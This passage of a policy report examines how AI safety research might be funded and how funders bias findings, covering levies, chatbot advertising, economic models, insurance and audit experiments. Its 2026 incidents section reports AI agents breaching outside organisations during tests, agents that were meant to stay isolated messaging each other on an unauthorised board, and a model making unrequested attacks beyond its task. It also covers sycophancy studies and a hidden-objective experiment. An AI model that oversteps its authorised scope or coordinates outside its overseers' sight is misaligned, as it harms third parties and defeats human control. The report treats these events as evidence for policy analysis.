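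| Mistral's proposal | 1% to 1.5% of revenue | Companies selling AI models in Europe, including foreign ones | New creative work and the cultural sector |

At 3 percent, the Casar tax would raise between $3.2 billion and $4.1 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $105 billion to $135 billion. That is 30 times as much as a typical safety levy of 0.1 percent would raise.

Under the Sanders bill, a company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury, halving everyone else's stake. Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value each year, or $25 billion from a $500 billion fund. But payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would presumably have to come from dividends, which companies without profits rarely pay. An independent commission would vote the public's shares and place directors on company boards,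 with public safety as one of its goals, but the bill does not fund safety research.

Mistral's proposed levy would protect developers that pay it from liability for training on material available online. This protection would be valuable to Mistral, which a French news site had accused of training on copyrighted books, although the company says it uses safeguards against this. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) cites a reported rate of 1 to 5 percent, which Mistral did not confirm. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* points out that the levy would not pay individual creators for their work, and that the European Parliament has rejected a flat payment in exchange for a general licence to train. A safety levy offers developers no comparable benefit, so they have less reason to support it.

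If each of these causes received its own ring-fenced tax, the total charge on AI companies would depend on how many campaigns succeeded. A treasury that collected one AI tax could compare the causes and decide how much each deserved. Safety research might do badly in that comparison because nobody can point to an accident it prevented, whereas people who get a job or a cheque know where it came from. This is a good reason to protect the research budget, but a dedicated tax is not the only way to do so.

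### One tax and a multi-year settlement

A mixed option would send the proceeds of an AI tax to the treasury and give safety research a fixed budget for several years. Suppose the tax raises £1 billion in its first year and the government promises the research body £100 million a year for five years. The body still gets £100 million if receipts fall to £600 million. If receipts triple instead, the treasury can spend the extra on childcare or defence, and the researchers do not have to rush to spend it.

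Britain already uses multi-year budgets, which HM Treasury's annual report for 2025–26 credits with giving departments more certainty. In *Hypothecated tax is no long-term solution for funding health and social care*, Tetlow argues that an earmarked tax is no substitute for a long-term agreement between the parties. The same reasoning applies to AI safety research, which costs little enough for a government to guarantee its funding even when tax receipts are poor. One-thirtieth of the revenue from a 3 percent tax would equal the revenue from a 0.1 percent levy on the same base.

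A settlement is weak because it is only a promise. DSIT treats the figures in its own four-year plans as a guide, and a new government could abandon them. A statute could require ministers to publish the settlement, explain any cut to legislators and give two years' notice of it, so that researchers could finish the work they had started. The government should also renew the settlement before it expires, because in the fourth year of a five-year settlement the research body could not safely promise anyone a three-year grant.

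## Do commercial incentives in AI markets pay for enough safety research?

A levy or guaranteed public budget achieves little if it funds research that AI companies would do anyway to keep their customers. How a company earns its money affects which safety work it has a reason to fund. AI companies earn theirs differently from social media companies, which could profit from harm, although critics often expect the two industries to behave the same way.

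### Selling attention and selling work

A website that depends on advertising gives its material away and sells the space beside it. Its revenue is the number of users multiplied by the hours each one spends there, the advertisements shown per hour and the price per advertisement. Suppose 10 million people spend 30 minutes a day on a site that shows 20 advertisements an hour at $5 per thousand. The site shows 100 million advertisements and earns $500,000 a day. If a wave of angry, false posts keeps people there for 33 minutes, it earns another $50,000 a day. The readers are worse off, but because they don't pay for the site, it loses money only if they leave, and the posts make them stay longer.

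Advertisers put some pressure on sites over the content they show. Few advertisers want their products next to a video of a beating, and a site that drives them away has to cut its ad prices. But this pressure applies only to material that embarrasses advertisers, and a vitamin seller may benefit from advertising beside a false story about vitamins.

AI developers mostly sell the work their models do. If a model invents court cases, the law firm that relied on them suffers and can switch to another developer. When customers pay a flat fee, the developer also gains nothing directly from longer use. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and uses $5 worth of computing leaves the developer $15, and doubling that use reduces the amount to $10.

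These incentives protect the customer. If the customer is a fraudster who wants convincing emails, a capable model serves the fraudster well, and the people who lose their savings have no contract with the developer. AI then has the same problem as the website, because the person who pays does not suffer the harm.

### Advertising in chatbots

The contrast became less clear in February 2026, when OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT. Users on the free and low-cost Go plans see ads, while Plus, Pro and Enterprise customers do not, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). The ad business reached a run rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). It had about 20,000 advertisers at that point, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By 21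 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the service covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

Advertising is still a small part of OpenAI's income. Its $1 billion advertising run rate is 1.4 percent of the higher estimate of the company's total run rate and 2.5 percent of the lower one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites a Fortune report that OpenAI is heading for $2.5 billion in "booked" advertising revenue this year. That is hard to reconcile with the run rate, because even at $1 billion a year from the first day of ads, OpenAI would have collected less than $600 million by the end of August. The larger figure probably assumes very fast growth or includes campaigns sold but not yet run.

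Anthropic has said it does not plan to carry advertisements, while Microsoft has had them in its Copilot assistant since 2023, according to The Standard's *Many AI companies will adopt advertising*. Google shows them in its search engine's AI-written answers. The Standard reports that Google is considering advertisements in its Gemini chatbot, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising Ads In Copilot* notes that Google has twice denied having such plans.

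ChatGPT advertising has plenty of room to grow. Only 43.4 percent of the American users who could see advertisements in ChatGPT see them, according to figures in Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem*. The research firm New Street expects the share of chats that carry advertisements to rise from 20 percent to 28 percent by 2030.

The effect on safety depends on what advertisers pay for. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says advertisers can pay for views or for clicks. Payment for views rewards long conversations, as on social media, while payment for clicks rewards conversations that lead to a shop, with the danger that the chatbot steers people towards a purchase. Digiday reports that most of OpenAI's campaigns now aim for clicks or similar results, which makes the business more like a search engine than a social media feed.

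OpenAI has promised that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not optimise for time spent. Reece (2026), in *Ads are coming to ChatGPT*, doubts that a company earning money from advertisements can resist optimising for more of them. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model trained to produce advertising revenue. A company could break such a promise unintentionally if it tested two versions of a model and kept the one that earned more, because that version's answers might encourage shopping.

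OpenAI also has commercial reasons to be careful. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports that its head of monetisation, Benji Shomair, ranks user trust first and advertisers third, and says the company refuses some of its partners' requests. After Anthropic mocked chatbot advertising in Super Bowl commercials, daily downloads of its Claude app peaked at about 225,000 in mid-February, up from about 63,000 in January. Some users may have wanted a chatbot without advertisements, but a Super Bowl commercial would raise downloads of almost any app.

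Advertisers want some protection too. OpenAI is giving them tools to avoid particular phrases and testing outside checks on where their ads appear, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. OpenAI also tries to keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable users, but shielding a grieving person from ads does nothing to improve the advice the chatbot gives that person.

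### Companions, flattery and charges for use

Companion products, which imitate a friend or romantic partner, weaken the contrast even without advertising. Subscribers pay for company, so emotional attachment is part of the product, and those who make friends elsewhere may cancel. The person paying is also the one who may be harmed, but a lonely user may not recognise the harm or want to stop.

Flattery creates a similar problem in ordinary chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real personal conflict with a model. Those who received flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. A developer that trained its model on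 these ratings would make it more flattering and therefore worse for users, even though they would prefer it.

The market can correct flattery by AI models when it is obvious. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that the model praised almost anything they said. The company explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Users are less likely to complain about milder flattery that they enjoy.

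Charging by the token, unlike a flat subscription, gives developers an incentive to let models use more tokens than a task needs. At $10 per million tokens, a developer earns $2 when an AI agent finishes a task in 200,000 tokens and $6 when it works inefficiently and uses 600,000. Competition should limit this, since customers can compare bills. The incentive to avoid refusals is a more serious problem for safety. When a model declines to write a fraudulent email, it produces only a sentence or two and the developer earns almost nothing, whereas under a flat subscription the refusal costs the developer no immediate revenue.

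### Which safety work has a buyer

The best test of whether the market will fund a kind of safety work is whether a customer would pay more for its results.

| Safety work | Who benefits | Would a buyer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Customers and people who rely on their work | Yes, because errors cost customers money |
| Data security | Customers and the people whose data they hold | Yes, especially firms with secrets or legal duties to protect |
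| Everyday misuse, such as fraud | Mostly strangers to the developer | Partly, because firms fear embarrassment, but the person misusing the model wants fewer safeguards |
| Catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon | Everyone | Very little, because the customer's own work gets no better |
| Loss of control | Everyone, including the developer | For agents that obey instructions today, but hardly for research on much more capable systems |
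| Effects on society, such as lost jobs or distrust of news | The public | Rarely, and some customers profit from the change that causes the harm |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) similarly distinguishes frequent product faults from rare disasters. Chatbots that invent company policies cause many small accidents and make banks reluctant to use AI for important tasks. A developer that solved this problem would win customers, so it has a strong incentive to spend heavily on it, but it gains no such advantage from preventing a catastrophe that may never happen.

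Timing further weakens the incentive to fund safety research. A start-up that misses its growth targets may lose its investors this year, while a catastrophe this year is unlikely, so its managers concentrate on meeting the targets. Haykel adds that political pressure to stay ahead of foreign rivals gives American developers another reason to put capability before safety.

Trout argues that safety research is neglected, citing a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted society to give it more or much more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, about the same proportion wanted more priority, but fewer wanted much more. This suggests that the experts consider catastrophic risks especially neglected. The survey is weak evidence about the size of the funding gap because it measures opinions, and researchers tend to favour more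 research.

### Where a company stops spending

Companies may do too little safety work even when it has a buyer, because they stop when the next project would cost more than they themselves would gain. In the invented example below, each project costs $10 million and the company receives a quarter of the benefit.

| Project | Gain to the developer | Gain to everyone, including the developer |
|---|---|---|
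| 1 | $25 million | $100 million |
| 2 | $15 million | $60 million |
| 3 | $10 million | $40 million |
| 4 | $6 million | $24 million |
| 5 | $3.5 million | $14 million |
| 6 | $2 million | $8 million |

The developer spends $30 million on the first three projects and stops. Projects 4 and 5 would cost another $20 million and bring society $38 million, so society loses a net benefit of $18 million if nobody does them. Project 6 isn't worth its cost to the developer or to society. An outside fund should therefore pay for projects 4 and 5. Paying for project 2 would only save the developer money.

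For catastrophes, the developer's share of the benefit of safety research can be much smaller. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. Research that halved the chance would be worth $500 million a year to the world but at most $50 million to the company's owners, because they cannot lose more than the company is worth.

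Lawyers call a company *judgment-proof* if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Trout examines whether AI developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and finds that the largest listed companies could but several start-ups might not. But Trout thinks the race for customers is at least as important. Requiring OpenAI and xAI to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, would probably not make their chief executives behave very differently.

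### Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out who would pay for safety training if every company cared only about profit. One company, the provider, trains a model, and several competing firms build products on it. For example, travel agencies might use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers but not the provider's.

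The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model. Each firm decides how much training to add, and finally the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost per sale, before the fee, is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's training and k is the firm's own. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, and b is the extra cost of accidents with only the most basic training. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because general training helps a travel agency less than training on its own data. A larger β means that accidents fall faster as training increases.

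An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more holidays. Some of its extra customers come from rivals, so they are a gain for the agency but not for the industry. Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm values a cut in its costs (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much as the industry does, where m is the number of firms and γ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how similar their products are. With five firms and a γ of 0.8, the ratio is about 3.7. If β is 1, each firm aims for almost twice as much safety training as would maximise the industry's profit.

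Competition can encourage safety, but adding competitors does not always make products safer. More rivals leave each firm with less profit to protect, which in Tsoy's model reduces the amount of training each firm aims for.

The provider has the opposite problem because its training helps all five agencies, but it receives only part of the benefit, through the fees it can negotiate. If it has half the bargaining power, charges a flat fee on top of its running costs and ρ is 0.5, it does a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit.

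Charging by the token reduces this further. A fee on each sale raises an agency's costs and loses it business to rivals, so in this example every dollar of fees costs the agency about $1.41. The agency therefore agrees to pay less, so the provider earns less from making the model safer and cuts its training to about an eighth of the best amount.

These fractions apply when the agencies also do some training. They then make up for what the provider leaves out, and the finished products are equally safe. The loss is mainly financial, because five firms pay separately for work that the provider could have done once. If the agencies do no training themselves, less training by the provider makes the products less safe.

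Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the provider's training and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. The reasoning resembles that for a levy, except that the money would go to the developer for work on its own model. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider would not change the amount of training, because the provider would raise its fees to cover the cost.

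Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk. It covers faults that more training data steadily reduces, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and its main measure of welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. A travel agency loses customers when its chatbot is wrong about refunds, but not when a stranger uses the same underlying AI model to attack a water company. Tsoy's model is therefore a good reason to expect the market to fund the work in the top rows of the table of safety work, but it is little guide to whether the market will fund the work in the bottom rows.

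### Why insurers would not fill the gap

In principle, an insurer that had to pay for the damage from a catastrophe would have a financial reason to prevent it, and might fund research into which precautions work. Trout, whose employer insures AI but did not fund Trout's paper, thinks a well-designed insurance requirement could improve safety.

Companies have less reason to fund safety research when their competitors also benefit from it. Trout argues that these spillovers, together with the high initial cost, probably lead developers to do too little exploratory safety research. Competing insurers would face the same problem. If one spent $50 million on a better way to control AI agents, every other insurer's claims would fall too, and the others could offer cheaper policies because they hadn't paid for the research.

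Trout would solve this by requiring developers to insure against catastrophes and encouraging them to use a single insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. An insurer that covered the whole industry would keep most of the savings from its research. American nuclear operators built a similar arrangement after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they realised that one carelessly run plant could ruin every operator's reputation. Their mutual insurer now requires members to belong to an industry body that inspects plants, and uses the inspections to help set premiums.

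Trout does not expect even this insurer to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its customers' existing products. An insurer has little reason to pay for a method that may make a different kind of AI safe in ten years. Trout considers public grants essential for exploratory research.

Such an insurer is also unlikely to appear without a law. The AI policies that Trout found cover small and medium product accidents. Insurers often exclude catastrophes or leave the market when they cannot estimate the losses, as they did with terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. They also struggle to reduce losses caused by criminals, who change their methods.

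Trout's mutual would resemble a levy in that the law would make developers pay into a common pool that supported safety research. But developers would elect the mutual's board, so they would have much more control over the research than they would under the independent committee that levy supporters propose.

### What companies publish and what they neglect

Companies' published papers give some idea of which research they choose to do. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, classified the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on three topics and did not expect the companies' incentives to pursue them to improve much:

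- *model organisms of misalignment*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it;
- *multi-agent safety*, the study of how several AI systems behave together;
- *safety by design*, the search for new kinds of AI that are safe because of how they work.

The forecast looks too pessimistic about the first topic. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Customers were unlikely to pay for that experiment directly, so companies do fund some research for other reasons, such as their staff's convictions or concern about their own future models.

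*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The study also found large gaps in research on misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, and AI in healthcare and finance.

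Neither study measures spending, and both miss work that companies keep secret. Strauss and colleagues also list false statements by models among the research gaps, although customers would gladly pay for a model that made none. Developers may well be researching this problem and keeping the results secret because they are valuable. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the lack of published work on addictive features, since a company that made its product less addictive would probably want the credit.

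### The pauses and incidents of 2026

The best evidence that developers will bear large costs for safety comes from the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause on its most capable models. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

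OpenAI has not published what the pauses cost. As a rough illustration, if a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, a two-week delay would postpone about $385 million of revenue, more than five times what OpenAI would owe under a 0.1 percent levy on the higher revenue figure. A company that accepts such a delay has strong reasons to avoid some kinds of harm.

Those reasons were partly commercial. An agent that exceeds its instructions might delete a customer's files, so businesses would not want GPT-6.1 Astra either. Politics also mattered, since a Senate investigation of OpenAI had begun before the September pause. A pause differs from research in that it gives a company time to repair its own systems, but other developers and the public learn from it only if the company publishes what it found.

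The pauses also followed failures that the companies had good reasons to prevent. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. This was a failure of multi-agent safety, one of the topics Delaney and colleagues had found the companies neglecting two years earlier. Anthropic disclosed that month that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

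These incidents do not prove that the companies spent too little, because some may have been hard to foresee however much the companies spent. But isolating a test from the internet is a much more familiar problem than controlling a system more capable than its designers. If companies can fail at the familiar problem when their reputations are at stake, it would be unwise to rely on the same incentives to solve the harder one.

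There is also little sign that newer models are more restrained. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation after switching off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, which the public version has. The model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The newer model's greater ability may explain part of the increase, since completing such an attack takes skill.

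OpenAI does not seem to have lost many customers over the attack on another company, Hugging Face. Its reported run rate rose sharply between mid-August and the end of September, after it had admitted that its agents were probably responsible, though the two estimates come from different reports and may not be comparable.

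## Does the payer influence the findings?

A developer that pays for a safety study has a stake in the result. The developer may lose customers if the study finds that its model deceives users, and it can advertise the result if the study finds the model harmless. Without asking anyone to lie, it can influence the choice of question, the design of the study, the interpretation of the results and the decision to publish them. The table below assumes that a levy funds the research and that an independent committee chooses and pays the researchers.

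| Route of influence | What a developer might do | What the levy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Pay for studies of rude answers and none of deception | The committee chooses the question, so withholding money no longer prevents a study |
| Design | Allow two days of testing, on a version with unusually strict safeguards | The committee approves the plan, but the developer still controls the model |
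| Interpretation | Favour evaluators who call serious faults minor | Evaluators no longer need the developer's next contract, though they may still want a job there |
| Publication | Keep an unwelcome report secret | Nothing, unless the law or the grant protects publication |

A levy therefore does most about the choice of question and the reward for lenient interpretation.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

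Economists have tested a similar separation on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). It covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, most of them textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories like these to submit a yearly audit. An auditor spends about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the regulator. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as in the auditee-pays model. Plants that reported a payment paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $510), although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many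 auditors probably did not take all the samples.

The ordinary system already had safeguards that AI proposals also rely on. The regulator certified audit teams and could decertify dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, the regulator, the plants and the auditors all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

Random assignment put 233 plants into a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

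- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, the pool paid accurate auditors 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

An auditor who invented the readings on ten visits would have had only an 11 percent chance (0.8^10) of escaping every re-check. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system to find out what was going unreported.

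The old system was hiding a great deal. Its auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but 59 percent of the re-checks exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The estimates for all pollutants together show how much the new system changed:

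| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were stricter at the plants in the new system, where their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant. The reform therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

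Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network the economists belong to, describes this as a 28 percent fall in emissions.

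This result is less secure than the one on false reports. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, so most of the evidence concerns water. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

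The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of plants within the limits barely rose. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator could act on them.

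### Why the experiment cannot isolate payment

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much pooled payment would achieve alone. It would probably achieve little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors could still attract business by being lenient. If auditors were assigned at random but their work wasn't re-checked, plants could still bribe them.

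Two comparisons suggest that checking the auditors mattered as well as changing who paid them. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Auditors at plants in the old system also became more accurate after a recent re-check. Neither comparison was part of the random assignment, so something else could explain the results.

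The pool also paid nearly twice the usual price, so a fund that copied the central payment but not the higher fee might get worse work. But higher income alone cannot explain the results, because firms that worked under both systems could have spent the extra money on better audits in both.

A separate part of the project tested whether more government inspections would help. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a second report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), gives preliminary results. Retired staff of the regulator raised the number of inspections from roughly two a year to four. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The report suggests that an inspection was still several steps away from any threat of punishment. An AI fund that only bought more evaluations might be similarly disappointing.

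### How far Gujarat resembles AI

The experiment tested pooled payment, but not a levy. The researchers raised the money themselves, so the plants had no contribution to withhold and no reason to lobby for control of the pool. AI developers that had to pay millions of dollars a year would have a contribution to withhold and a reason to lobby.

Re-checking results is also harder in AI than in pollution monitoring. A second team measuring the particles in a chimney with the same equipment can expect a similar number, while two competent teams testing a model for deception may get different results because they wrote different questions or gave the model different tools. A fund could still pay for repeat tests, but it could not safely cut an evaluator's pay whenever a second team got a different result.

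Random assignment works only if several auditors can do the same job. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms, but evaluators of frontier AI often specialise. Brundage and colleagues note that Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a random draw could assign a specialist in biological risks to a study of deception. A fund could draw at random from the bidders qualified for each job, but some jobs may have only one qualified bidder.

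Changing the payer did not make reluctant plants take part. Each year, about 30 percent of plants in the new system failed to submit an audit, much the same as in the old system, and many escaped punishment. If AI developers could refuse access as easily, even an honest, well-paid evaluator would have nothing to examine.

The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which helped fund the study, says the Gujarat reform was influential partly because industry, auditors and others broadly agreed that the old system was failing. 3ie reports that the regulator adopted random assignment and re-checks in 2015. AI developers have accepted outside evaluators, but they still negotiate over whom to admit and what to show them.

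### Who pays for drug trials

Medicine has many more studies to compare, because most clinical trial reports name their funders. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers on drug and medical device research for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

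Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the sponsor's product worked (margin of error 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched results 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others, although only six papers examined this.

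TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for the full reporting of medical trials, says the routes of influence in the review include how questions are framed and the selective reporting of favourable results. But the explanation could also be innocent, since companies may mainly sponsor trials of products they have good reason to think will work.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) covers 509 psychiatric drug trials and compares those that tested the same pairs of drugs but had different funders. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer paid for the trial. Because the drugs were the same, the comparison largely rules out the explanation that results differ because funders test different drugs. MedPath, a site that reports on clinical trials, gives the example of the antidepressants Effexor and Prozac, where Effexor did better in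 12 of the 14 trials its maker funded but in only 1 of 3 independent trials. Three trials are too few to prove much on their own.

Most of the difference came from which trials were published. Oostrom traced 77 unpublished trials, and adding some of them to the data reduced the sponsorship effect by 20 percent, according to Health Tech World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials*. The published trials could each be accurate and still mislead doctors, who never saw the failures. An outside researcher quoted in Drug Discovery News warns that the findings may not apply to other kinds of drugs.

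Company funding does not always produce more favourable results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examined animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in the independent studies. Yet 18 of the 19 company-funded studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. This difference could be chance, but it shows why interpretation should be assessed separately from results.

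The comparison with medicine fits AI evaluations better than general safety research. A developer that commissions a test of its own model is in much the same position as a company that sponsors a trial of its own drug, since both can benefit from publishing only favorable results. A grant to study deception in many companies' models has no single product that favorable findings would promote. The funder is more likely to influence which questions researchers ask, and comparing the results of similar trials would not detect that influence.

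### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling bonds chose and paid the credit-rating agency that judged how likely the bonds were to default, and investors relied on that rating. Some of the least accurate ratings were for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), investments that bundle many loans together. A bank that disliked one agency's opinion of a CDO could try another agency.

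Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that looked for bias in credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside a single rating agency and found that the team monitoring existing CDOs made more accurate judgments than the team handling new business. The gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by bond issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

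These studies support the suspicion that the payer mattered, but neither randomly assigned who paid, and rating agencies also made honest mistakes about how many borrowers would default at once. Charging investors instead is not an easy solution, because a rating is useful to everyone who learns of it and each investor can wait for someone else to buy it.

Reforms mostly didn't change who paid for ratings. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required upfront payment. An agency could then earn something even if the bank chose a competitor, but it still had a reason to please the bank in order to win the next job.

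American accounting reform has the same limitation. It created a board to supervise auditors, funded by a levy on public companies, but each company still pays its own auditor, so the conflict of interest remains. A legislature that copied this model for AI could have a well-funded regulator supervising evaluators who still depended on developers for their income.

### Influence through access

Researchers can depend on a company without taking its money. The outside academics who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election took no pay from Meta, but its staff handled the raw data, so the academics needed the company's cooperation. A levy could have paid for more researchers without giving them direct access to the data.

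AI researchers have the same problem when a question requires a developer's models or internal records. This may help explain why Strauss and colleagues found companies paying less attention to problems that appear after release, but researchers' own interests could also explain it. A count of topics cannot separate these causes, and it is weak evidence about whether funding changes a study's results.

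The pressure on AI evaluators is easier to describe than to measure. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and have considerable power over the terms. An evaluator that wants to examine the next model may avoid a finding that would annoy the company. Bad publicity adds to the pressure, because a developer that receives it after admitting a fault may reveal less next time.

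Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier developers largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing and what the public sees. They cite reports that developers have limited information about their models and set very short deadlines. A short deadline can bias a result even if nobody intends it to. If a dangerous behaviour appears on average once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator with time for 100 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of missing it (0.999^100), while one with time for 3,000 has about a 5 percent chance.

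METR's work at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack shows that refusing a developer's money does not solve this problem. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant computer systems. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI may have had sound security reasons for some of the limits, but they would have made faults harder to find whoever paid the investigators.

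In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. The embedded evaluators who arrived that autumn can see more of how a company works, but agreements still restrict what some of them may publish.

This is good evidence that developers can influence evaluations, but much weaker evidence that they have changed particular findings. Contracts often keep the details private, and an outsider reading a mild report cannot easily tell whether the evaluator softened it or found nothing serious. Several of the researchers who describe the pressure work for evaluation groups, which would benefit from more access and independent funding.

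There is little direct evidence that another way of paying would work better. Brundage and colleagues write that evidence on the alternatives "remains limited", and are most interested in payment by regulators or insurers. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, much as an investor does when a rating is too generous. But this gives the insurer no reason to assess catastrophes it refuses to cover.

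A government could improve the evidence by repeating the Gujarat experiment on ordinary AI products. Frontier developers are too few for a useful random trial, but many companies sell tutoring or recruitment programs. A regulator could let half of them choose their evaluators, assign evaluators to the rest from a central pool, and pay a second team to re-check both groups. If it varied the payment and the re-checks separately, it could also learn which mattered.

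### Other funders have interests too

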